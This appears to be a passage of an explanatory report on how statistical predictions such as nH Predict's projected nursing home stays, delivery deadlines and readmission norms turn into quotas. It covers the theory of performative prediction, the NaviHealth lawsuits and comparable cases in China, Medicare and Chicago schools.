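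The stable ceiling of 10 days fails in the opposite way. It is calibrated and has no error, but only because the insurer has removed every difference between the patients.

### Why people might hold back

The case managers in these examples respond to each prediction without thinking about the next one. But people who know that a good result will make their next target harder have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It was a familiar problem in Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year. Martin Weitzman analyzed the effect mathematically in 1980.

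Suppose a nursing home earns a bonus of $100 for each day by which its average stay falls below the target, and this year's average becomes next year's target. If it cuts its average stay by a day this year and then returns to its usual average, it gains $100 now and loses $100 next year. If the target moves only halfway to the latest average each year, the home loses $50 next year, $25 the year after, and so on. At 10% interest, those losses are worth about $83 today, so the cut earns only about $17. Managers may therefore leave waste in place to keep next year's target easy.

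This restraint depends on people seeing a link between their own results and their own targets. One nursing home among thousands hardly affects a model that an insurer trains on national data, so it can cut stays without tightening its own target. This separation is an advantage in Shleifer's scheme for hospital prices, but it would be a disadvantage in the ceiling example, because the nursing homes together lower the average and none of them has much reason to stop.

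### Thresholds and strong responses

The theorem assumes that small changes in a model have small effects, but organizations often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

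A hospital's predictions of readmission could alternate between 0% and 100% each time it retrains its model. Suppose every patient will be readmitted unless a nurse calls, and nurses call only patients whose predicted risk is above 50%. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, the nurses call everyone and nobody returns. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so the nurses stop calling and everyone returns. The next model predicts 100% again. This is a medical version of an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues in which no stable model exists.

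When behavior responds strongly to a model, a stable model can be hard to find even without a cutoff. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even slightly, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the model. It concerns models with many parameters, not the one-number examples above, which can be solved by hand.

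Farina and Perdomo found a way around both problems by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. If an organization retrains with a suitable method and then picks at random among all the models it has trained so far, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. This means that no single model would have done noticeably better on average over the data the mixture produces. If the hospital retrains on its whole history instead of only the latest round, its predictions settle near 50%. It then has no reason to replace its models, which is all that stability means here, but the nurses still call patients in some rounds and not in others.

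### Responses that take time

In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one anybody had deployed. But people and organizations adjust gradually. Li and Wai (2021) note in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* that a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history that suits a bank's new model. A nursing home may likewise need time to hire discharge planners or arrange care at home.

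Suppose *a* is eventually 0.8, but stays move only a quarter of the remaining way toward their new level each year. If the insurer lowers its prediction by one day, stays are 0.2 days shorter after one year, 0.35 after two and 0.8 in the long run. Someone who evaluated the effect after one year would conclude that the prediction has little influence.

Memory can also make the feedback unstable. Brown and colleagues consider an outcome that equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. If ε is 0.4, outcomes settle at 5. If ε is 0.6, they go from 10 to 13 to 16.6 and keep growing, although the basic theorem would allow any ε below 1. With memory, the limit in this example is one half, because the previous outcome affects the next one both directly and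 through the prediction.

### Changes that the model didn't cause

Hospital stays also change for reasons unrelated to predictions. Surgeons develop gentler operations, and, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, populations age. A model retrained on Swiss hospital records from before national DRG payment would have predicted shorter stays each year even if no one was aiming for its predictions.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change in a model where a share 1 − α of the data responds to the predictions and the remaining share α changes independently of them. The condition for retraining to work becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest value of the independent share over the period. If a fifth of the cases don't respond to the predictions, the limit on ε is 1.25 times the old one.

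That fifth would keep the prediction from falling forever in the worst case in the table of case managers, where *a* is 1. Suppose 80% of patients leave 0.2 days before the predicted day and the other 20% stay as long as they need, 20 days on average. The prediction now settles at 19.2 days because the stays of that 20% still reflect actual need. If better surgery then cuts their average need to 18 days, the stable prediction falls to 17.2 days.

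When the data also change for reasons other than the model, the stable point that retraining approaches moves. Lee and Zrnic tested this in simulations based on credit records of 30,000 people. Retraining did worse when a large part of the data was outside the model's influence and changed at random from round to round, but a large uninfluenced part helped if it stayed the same. In practice, an organization sees only the total change and needs a further test to find out how much its own model caused.

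A company's records can also be a poor guide to people outside them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's effect on the people in its data, such as an app's existing users, from its effect on the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the data fulfill the predictions while the population does the opposite. The paper finds a trade-off between using a model to change the world and using it to learn about the world. If an insurer enforces its predictions among its own members, the model will look excellent in the insurer's records, but those records will be of little use for estimating how long patients elsewhere need care.

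### Low error and good outcomes

These results all take the loss function as given, and the examples above use one that measures error. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) observe that accuracy can be paradoxical when predictions determine interventions, and that a loss function can also reward good outcomes.

The nurses' phone calls show how much this choice can matter. If the hospital has to keep one prediction for everybody, a prediction of exactly 50% gives the lowest possible squared error, 0.25, but nobody gets a call and every patient comes back. At 51%, everyone gets a call and nobody comes back, but the error rises to 0.26. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy would therefore choose 50%. If the loss counted readmissions and the cost of the calls, the hospital would probably choose 51%.

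A hospital can count readmissions, but an insurer would need to know how many days each of the three nursing home patients needed. It can't learn this from its records, because after the first round they contain no stay longer than 20 days.

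## What happened when an insurer managed care to a predicted discharge date?

NaviHealth, which predicted the 17-day stay for the man with the broken shoulder, is the closest real counterpart to the insurer in these examples. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from four STAT articles that Ross and Herman wrote in 2023, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group has since given its own account of its procedures in a class action against it.

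### What nH Predict takes in and returns

Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, built NaviHealth around an algorithm from SeniorMetrix, a small company he bought for $6 million and renamed. He sold NaviHealth in 2015 for $410 million, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. By 2023 NaviHealth worked for insurers with more than 15 million Medicare Advantage members, including UnitedHealth's competitor Humana.

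A case manager using the tool, nH Predict, enters a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and ability to do everyday things, such as read a newspaper or get to the toilet. The software uses the most similar of the 6 million patients in its database to produce a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function patients may regain, how much therapy and help they will need and how likely they are to return to hospital, and reports where similar patients went next. NaviHealth ran the tool first while the patient was in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing home. Several former employees found the results helpful and objected only to how managers used them.

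NaviHealth said it built the database over many years from providers' reports and included other Medicare Advantage members, but it declined to give much more detail. A recorded stay of 14 days may therefore mean that a patient recovered in 14 days or that an insurer stopped paying. Outsiders also can't tell whether the database includes stays that NaviHealth itself shortened. If it does, that would create the same feedback as in the retraining examples.

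### From prediction to denial

The records of Frances Walter, the woman with the shattered shoulder, show how a predicted stay of 16.6 days could lead to a refusal to pay. They date from June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, which her insurer had hired to manage nursing home care. NaviHealth's staff repeatedly referred to the prediction when they assessed whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director, a physician who reviews such cases, concluded that she had recovered enough to leave and cited the 16.6 days. While Walter fought the decision, she had to spend her life savings and enroll in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

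A physician therefore made the medical judgment, as NaviHealth says happens before every denial. But the physician also cited the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth Group describes the current procedure in its court filing. About 1,500 care coordinators, whom Ross and Herman call case managers, review ongoing stays. These nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals may approve more days but not refuse them. A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is still medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who checks the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. Those criteria require, among other things, that the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only in a nursing home. According to UnitedHealth, medical directors do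 this review without relying on nH Predict.

The prediction can still affect when coverage ends. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, though it says the schedule depends on their clinical judgment. Suppose a coordinator plans a review for day 15 because the tool predicts a 17-day stay. If the review leads to a denial, coverage will end around day 17 even if the physician never saw the prediction. So payment stopping on the predicted day is weak evidence that anyone treated the prediction as binding. Hospital review committees similarly time their checks by median stays.

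Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth also instructed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the projected date. In one training document, the company told them to mention the tentative date on their first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and to discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. In another, it suggested a reply to nurses who argued that a patient could not leave safely. Coordinators could explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That question turns the prediction into a norm, since it asks the nurse to justify a longer stay. NaviHealth said it had designed the document to draw out evidence that a patient needed to stay.

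The projected date could still change. In 2022 NaviHealth told Gloria Bent that her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, would leave his nursing home on July 4, about halfway through the eight weeks his doctors had recommended. It then dropped that date and issued its first denial on July 23. The Bents won two appeals but lost a third, and Gary went home with a fever. The next morning he did not know who he was, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. It is unclear from this account whether a longer stay would have prevented the illness, though nurses might have noticed it sooner.

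### A goal of less than 1%

Former employees said the use of the tool changed after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth. One said it had been a way to anticipate how long a patient would stay, but became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences."

In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that physicians were ending coverage for seriously ill patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor said that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of these complaints and trains physicians to read every document in a case. Workload may be part of the explanation. If 1,500 coordinators each follow 27 patients, as one did in 2023, each of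 the 122 medical directors covers about 330 current patients. Only some of those patients need a physician's decision.

By 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. NaviHealth tightened this goal to less than 1% in 2023. Ross and Herman found the newer goal in one case manager's performance goals and in a presentation that tracked a larger group against it month by month.

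The margin applies to all of a case manager's patients together. If nH Predict projects 10 days for each of ten patients, the total is 100 days and the limit is 101. If one patient needs 20 days, the other nine must together stay at least 9 days less than projected, an average of one day each. Under the 3% goal, they would have had to stay 7 days less. The case manager doesn't have to send the slower patient home on day 10, but has to shorten the others' stays to compensate, whether or not they recover early.

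A case manager would often miss this goal by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, all patients stay as long as they need, and their stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days. For 27 patients with a projected stay of 17 days each, the total is 459 days and the 1% margin is 4.6 days. Chance would typically move the total by about 42 days, so the case manager would exceed the limit about 46% of the time. Even over a year, with about 580 patients, the case manager would exceed it about 30% of the time. Across 100,000 patients, chance would typically move the total by only about 0.15%. A 1% margin is therefore a poor measure of one employee's work, though it is a sensible check on the predictions for a whole company.

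The 2023 goal may not have been stricter in practice, because it included "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If one of the ten patients goes back to hospital after 2 days, the other nine can stay 99 days in total under the 2023 goal, 10% more than projected. If the 2022 goal left such patients out, the nine could have stayed only 92.7 days. Including short stays also means that a patient who gets worse and returns to hospital helps the case manager meet the goal.

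Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the goal, which would make it a quota. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

### The company's reply

UnitedHealth denies that NaviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or gives staff incentives to do so. It describes the tool as a guide that helps providers and families prepare for the care a patient will need in the nursing home and afterward. It says that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions and base them on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal.

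A spokesperson said that the 1% goal comes from company-wide data and is one of several performance measures. If a case manager misses it, a supervisor looks more closely at the possible reasons. The spokesperson said the company does not apply the goal to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes NaviHealth, said in 2026 that qualified physicians determine medical necessity, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. NaviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024.

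Even if most of this is true, the goal could still shorten stays, because coordinators decide which cases reach a physician. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted date, and in 40 cases two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the patient still qualifies. Without a goal, coordinators approve 30 of these stays and refer 10 to a physician, who refuses 5. With a goal, they refer all 40, and the physician refuses 20. The physician applies the same criteria both times and never looks at the prediction, but four times as many of these patients lose coverage.

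The internal documents don't settle the matter either, since they show what managers asked for but not how long patients would otherwise have stayed. In a 2022 paper, Optum executives reported that NaviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. That suggests a large effect on care, but the saving could come from cutting unnecessary days or necessary ones. Ross and Herman reported that, as of 2023, NaviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs in practice and could not cite any peer-reviewed study comparing the predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients.

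### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs in the class action allege that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate" (complaint quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). The insurance industry critic Wendell Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

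On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would go unchallenged. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The 200 appeals don't narrow that range much, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a determined relative.

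Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict projected a 15-day stay, although her doctor had told her to keep her weight off the leg for at least six weeks. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, ended coverage shortly after the projected date. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls. They lost the first two stages of the appeal, the second before an outside organization that reviews such cases for Medicare. Millam went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000, and in November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay it in full. Anyone who counted reversals only through the second stage would have recorded her denial as correct.

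The 0.2% figure is also doubtful as an appeal rate for people who lose rehabilitation coverage. Patients in all Medicare Advantage plans filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 to keep such coverage from ending. If only 0.2% of affected patients had appealed, insurers would have ended coverage more than 110 million times that year, in a program with about 31 million members. The plaintiffs' figure probably describes a much wider group.

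Patients can also appeal more than once, so a single patient can account for several denials and reversals. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request updated records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that NaviHealth could start its next review. In her experience, a successful appeal gained the patient three or four days. NaviHealth said it may issue another denial because an obstacle to going home has been removed, for example when a family installs a ramp, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

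Even a perfect sample of appeals would measure wrong denials rather than the model's errors. When an insurer ends a stay on the predicted day, the prediction counts as accurate even if the denial was wrong. High reversal rates are also common across the industry. Potter notes that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

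### Refused admissions

Official investigations have produced better data, but mostly about patients whom insurers kept out of a facility in the first place. In October 2024, Senate investigators published a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, drawing on more than 280,000 pages of documents. In June 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published two reports based on requests that insurers handled in June 2024. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) summarized the findings in a letter to UnitedHealthcare.

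UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict to review admission requests, and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse them. The company also says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy than nursing homes. If these claims are right, the tool can't have directly influenced any of the refusals in the 2024 data.

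| Finding | What it counts | Could nH Predict have played a part, on UnitedHealth's account? |
|---|---|---|
| More than doubled in the two years after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth | UnitedHealthcare's rate of refusing nursing home admissions | Only in coordinators' reviews |
| 12.6% in 2022, 12.9% in June 2024 | The same rate | Not in 2024 |
| 66%, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers | UnitedHealthcare's refusals of admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities | No |
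| 99.7% | Appealed refusals of nursing home admission that UnitedHealthcare reversed | No |
| Nearly 50% higher than at other insurers | NaviHealth's rate of refusing skilled nursing care to people who already lived in nursing homes | No |

The first finding is the most suggestive, because the refusal rate rose after NaviHealth's purchase. But NaviHealth also restricted admissions through written rules unrelated to a predicted length of stay. According to documents that Ross and Herman obtained, until November 2023 frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents and had to send those requests to a physician. One current and one former employee said physicians almost always refused the requests. NaviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician.

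These findings are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare and NaviHealth refused a lot of care that patients then obtained on appeal. They can't show whether patients who were admitted to a nursing home left too early. Refusals also change which patients are admitted, so comparing average stays before and after 2020 could mislead in either direction.

### The lawsuits

The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023 and is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict to end his coverage too early. By Potter's account, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that his medical records show the fractures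 and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies using the tool in the way the plaintiffs describe.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. Proving that the predictions were inaccurate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the plaintiffs to win.

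One of the plaintiffs' theories of damages doesn't depend on lost days of care either. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. On September 1, 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add the filed-rate defense in response, which says that courts can't second-guess prices a regulator has approved.

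The case is still some way from trial. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set December 6, 2027, as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because on September 1 she asked both sides to propose new deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). As of October 12, Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order from September 18, but no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on its merits.

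*Barrows*, a similar class action against Humana over its use of nH Predict, was still pending in September 2026. Humana says that only physicians issue denials and that it uses its tools to speed up and approve requests. Susan Hagood's family is part of the case. Humana refused to pay for a long-term hospital that her doctors had recommended, paid for a nursing home instead and stopped after two weeks. Her family appealed the end of the nursing home coverage and lost. Because Hagood's case involves both a refused admission and a shortened stay, it would be hard to attribute what happened to her to a predicted date alone.

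The Lokken plaintiffs have already won access to records that could answer some of the open questions. In its *Order* of March 9 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), the court, through Elkins, told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017, two years before it began using nH Predict for its own members. They include policies on nursing home stays, discussions and analyses of nH Predict, projected savings from buying NaviHealth, and files from the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth must also produce pay, performance and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors, which could show what happened to employees who missed the 1% goal.

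Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later in the case. She also denied the plaintiffs' request for the tool's data, rules and source code. Unless UnitedHealth's own analyses include a test of the tool's accuracy, the plaintiffs will have little to test it with.

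## When does a forecast turn into a quota?

According to former employees, NaviHealth turned a predicted length of stay into a quota by writing it into case managers' performance goals. Insurers also gained from short stays, staff could influence when a stay ended, and patients who wanted more days had to appeal. We can't tell from one company which of these conditions mattered. Food delivery platforms in China, Medicare (through its readmission penalties) and a Chicago school district have also tied consequences to statistical predictions or norms, in quite different circumstances.

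### Delivery times in China

When someone orders lunch on a Chinese delivery platform such as Meituan or Ele.me, software predicts how long the restaurant will take to cook it and how long a rider will need to collect and deliver it. The platform sets the rider's deadline from these predictions. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of the system, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

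Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were a minute late. Riders attached to a delivery station normally had to keep late orders to 3%, and a worse rate could reduce the whole station's income, including the supervisor's. The platforms also ranked stations every year, and those in the bottom 10% of a region risked elimination.

Riders made up time by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. One rider on the edge of Shanghai estimated that this saved five minutes an order. Suppose ten riders cover the same route. Six obey the law and take 30 minutes, and four ride against traffic and take 25, so the average is 28. If the platform makes 28 minutes the deadline, the six law-abiding riders are late. If three of them start riding against traffic too, the average falls to 26.5 minutes, and once everyone does, it falls to 25. Caixin Global (2020) described a similar "vicious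 cycle" in which riders raced to meet a time goal and then saw it reduced.

The riders' data may not explain all of the reductions. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan about speeding up, so Meituan's managers probably chose at least some of the cuts. Better evidence that fast rides affected the predictions came five years later from Shanghai's market regulator. In 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a city legislator, the regulator addressed public concern that traffic violations kept shortening the predicted times. It said platforms had removed orders with traffic violations or implausibly short times from the algorithm's samples. The samples had therefore probably contained such orders, though the regulator didn't say how much they had affected the predictions.

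The deadline also covered things riders could not control. A rider told the AFP reporters Seow and Zhang (2021) that the allotted time included cooking, and that riders took the blame for delays. Meituan's own algorithm expert had said that cooking times were hard to predict even from past orders. If a kitchen takes ten minutes longer than predicted, the rider can make up the time only by riding or climbing stairs faster.

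### How the deadlines changed

Soon after the *Renwu* article appeared, Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer, Sixth Tone reported. Since 2023, an industry code in Shanghai has called for deadlines of at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 kilometers, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). This limit is weak because it would have permitted every cut the station manager described.

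Under a Chinese national standard from December 2025, food delivery platforms should assume that riders average no more than 15 kilometers an hour, so 3 kilometers should take at least 12 minutes of riding. The standard is only a recommendation, but *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) reported that Meituan, JD and Taobao all said they would follow it. As of May 2026, no Chinese law set a minimum delivery time.

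The platforms have also changed the penalties. Meituan began replacing late fines with a points system in one city in December 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. China Daily reported that by October 2025 Meituan was testing a system without fines in more than 30 cities and had promised to end late fines by the end of the year, while Ele.me was testing point deductions. Under a points system the platform still counts a late order against the rider, so whether the deadline remains a quota depends on what riders gain or lose through their points. A rider told China Daily in May 2026 that penalties for lateness had ended early that year, but in August Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) still described riders as incurring them.

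The most precise change so far is in several cities where Meituan now combines live traffic-light data with a rider's location and adds the time spent at red lights back to the deadline. The system reached all 4,253 signal-controlled intersections in Wuxi on August 17. A month later, *让骑手等得起红灯，这事为什么无比重要？* (傅, 2026) reported that it had extended 1.7 million orders there by an average of 54 seconds.

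Meituan's model already allowed for red lights on average. A commentary, 虎嗅网's *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026), gives the example of a model that allows 40 seconds for an intersection where a rider waits 100. Until now the rider absorbed the model's 60-second error, and now the platform does. But one rider worried that the platform would use the extra time to assign six or seven orders at once instead of four. The rider would then be just as rushed despite the later deadline.

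### Expected readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare has reduced payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, from the agency that runs Medicare, lists six conditions and procedures that count, including heart failure, pneumonia and hip or knee replacement. For each one, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio:

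excess readmission ratio = predicted readmission rate / expected readmission rate.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with heart failure and 53 return. A statistical model estimates that 46 would return to an average hospital treating the same patients, an expected rate of 23%. Some of the difference may be chance, so the model moves the hospital's figure partway toward the average, perhaps to 50, or 25%. CMS calls this the predicted rate, although it describes patients who have already gone home. The ratio of the predicted rate to the expected rate is 25/23, or about 1.09. In this report's terms, the expected rate is a norm that the payment cut turns into a quota.

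The penalty applies to the hospital's base payments for all its Medicare cases, not only those for heart failure, and CMS caps it at 3%. A hospital with $100 million in such payments could lose up to $3 million a year. But in fiscal year 2026, 21.8% of hospitals had no penalty, 70.1% had a penalty below 1%, and 8.1% had a penalty of 1% or more, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

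Because the standard is relative, a hospital can improve without reducing its penalty. If every hospital cut its readmissions by a tenth, the expected rates would also fall by a tenth once CMS refitted the model, and the ratio in the example would still be 1.09. The expected rates would fall slowly because CMS uses a rolling three-year period. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the 2026 penalties are based on patients discharged between July 2021 and June 2024.

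The model also leaves out factors that hospitals have little control over. For example, poorer patients may return more often because nobody at home can help them. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has compared hospitals with others that have a similar share of patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid. In 2026 the average penalty was 0.33% for hospitals with the most such patients and 0.35% for those with the fewest.

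### Did fewer readmissions cost lives?

A hospital can reduce readmissions by calling patients after discharge and checking that they have the right medicines. It can also reduce them by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them under observation without formally admitting them, which is enough care for some patients. But if a woman with heart failure needs a hospital bed and doesn't get one, the hospital's readmission ratio improves while she is in danger. HSCRC, Maryland's hospital regulator, describes a broader measure that would count her emergency visit and her time under observation as well as any readmission.

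Researchers disagree about whether the program increased deaths. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) examined Medicare records from 2006 to 2014, including 4 million hospital stays for heart failure. Readmissions after these stays were level until the government announced the program in 2010, then fell. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% over the whole period. But after adjusting for how sick patients were, the researchers found that the increase had begun by 2007, before the announcement. They concluded that there was no evidence the program had raised mortality.

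Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied similar Medicare data and found, more worryingly, that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia rose faster after the announcement than the earlier trend implied. The increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

The two results for heart failure are closer than the conclusions drawn from them. In Khera and colleagues' adjusted figures, the death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points per month before the announcement and by 0.010 per month afterward. If that faster rise was real, it would have added about 0.18 points after 30 months, or roughly two deaths per 1,000 patients. The statistical uncertainty ranges from slightly fewer deaths than expected to about 4.5 more per 1,000. The study therefore can't rule out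 a harm large enough to matter, even though it didn't detect one.

The timing doesn't clearly show that the penalties caused the harm either. Deaths in hospital from heart failure had been falling, nearly stopped falling after the announcement, and began falling again when the penalties started, which is when one would expect harmful penalties to make things worse. The disagreement is sharper on pneumonia, because Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge stopped rising once the government had announced the program.

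The evidence on deaths is less worrying for heart attack patients. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compares their death rates after discharge with a projection of the earlier trend. By the penalty period, the rate for Black patients was 1.5 percentage points below the projection, while the rate for white patients was about as projected. Overall, the evidence that penalties reduced readmissions is considerably better than the evidence that they caused deaths, but it remains possible that they caused deaths among heart failure patients.

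### A graduation forecast in Chicago

Chicago's public schools used a much simpler predictor. Students counted as "on track" if, in their first year of high school (ninth grade), they earned at least five full-year course credits and failed no more than one semester of a core subject. *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation* (Allensworth and Easton, 2005) found that about 81% of on-track students graduated within four years, compared with 22% of the others.

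The district began judging high schools partly by their share of students on track. It also gave schools lists of students who were falling behind, so teachers could step in before the end of the year. The on-track rate rose from 57% in 2007 to 82% in 2013.

A school can raise this rate by helping a student pass algebra, or by giving the student a D instead of an F. If teachers had only become more lenient, the rate would have improved while students were no more likely to finish school. In *Preventable Failure*, Roderick, Kelley-Kemple and colleagues (2014) followed students at 20 schools that improved early. Graduation rates at these schools rose by 8 to 20 percentage points. Average scores on the ACT, a college admission test that the schools' teachers don't grade, stayed about the same even though more students remained in school long enough to take it.

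The test scores indicate that the gains were probably at least partly real, but they don't rule out some lenient grading. Lenient grading could itself help students graduate, since a diploma depends on passing courses. Schools can also manipulate graduation figures. After journalists found in 2015 that schools had recorded some dropouts as transfers, the district lowered its published graduation rate for 2014 from 69.4% to 66.3%. That correction is much smaller than the rise in the on-track rate, but it shows why graduation rates are an imperfect check on the on-track rate when schools report both.

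### A discharge date on a ward screen

Hospitals can also use AI tools that predict when each patient will be ready to leave. As with a predicted nursing home stay, staff and families can use the date to plan, or managers can hold staff to it.

Suppose the software predicts on Monday that a man with pneumonia will go home on Thursday, but he still needs oxygen then and stays until Saturday. If the hospital ranks its wards each month by the share of patients who leave by the predicted date, his late discharge counts against his ward. A trial at this hospital that found shorter stays would be testing the ranking as well as the prediction.

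Which prediction the hospital uses for the ranking also matters. Many such tools could update the date every day as new test results arrive. If the software changes its prediction on Wednesday evening to Saturday, and the man leaves on Saturday, he is on time by the latest date but two days late by the original one. The latest date reflects changes in the patient's condition, whereas measuring wards against the original date pressures them to fit the patient's stay to the first prediction and gives them a reason to dispute any date that looks too early on the first day.

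### Which conditions matter?

Six features of these cases could plausibly help to turn a forecast or a norm into a quota.

| Condition | Delivery deadlines | Expected readmissions | Chicago's on-track rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people judged can change the outcome | Partly: riding time, but not cooking time | Partly: follow-up care and decisions to admit | Yes: extra help or easier grading |
| Someone gains from errors in one direction | Yes: faster delivery | Yes: fewer readmissions | Yes: more students on track |
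| The number is precise and individual | Yes: a time for every order | No: a ratio for each hospital | Partly: a status for each student, but a rate for each school |
| Someone counts deviations and expects a reason | Yes | Counted, but a reason makes no difference | Yes |
| The people judged cannot easily contest the number | Yes, by riders' accounts | Partly: hospitals can check the calculation but not correct the claims data | Less so: the rule is simple to check |
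| Results feed the next model | Yes, though platforms now exclude some rides | Yes | No: the definition stays the same |

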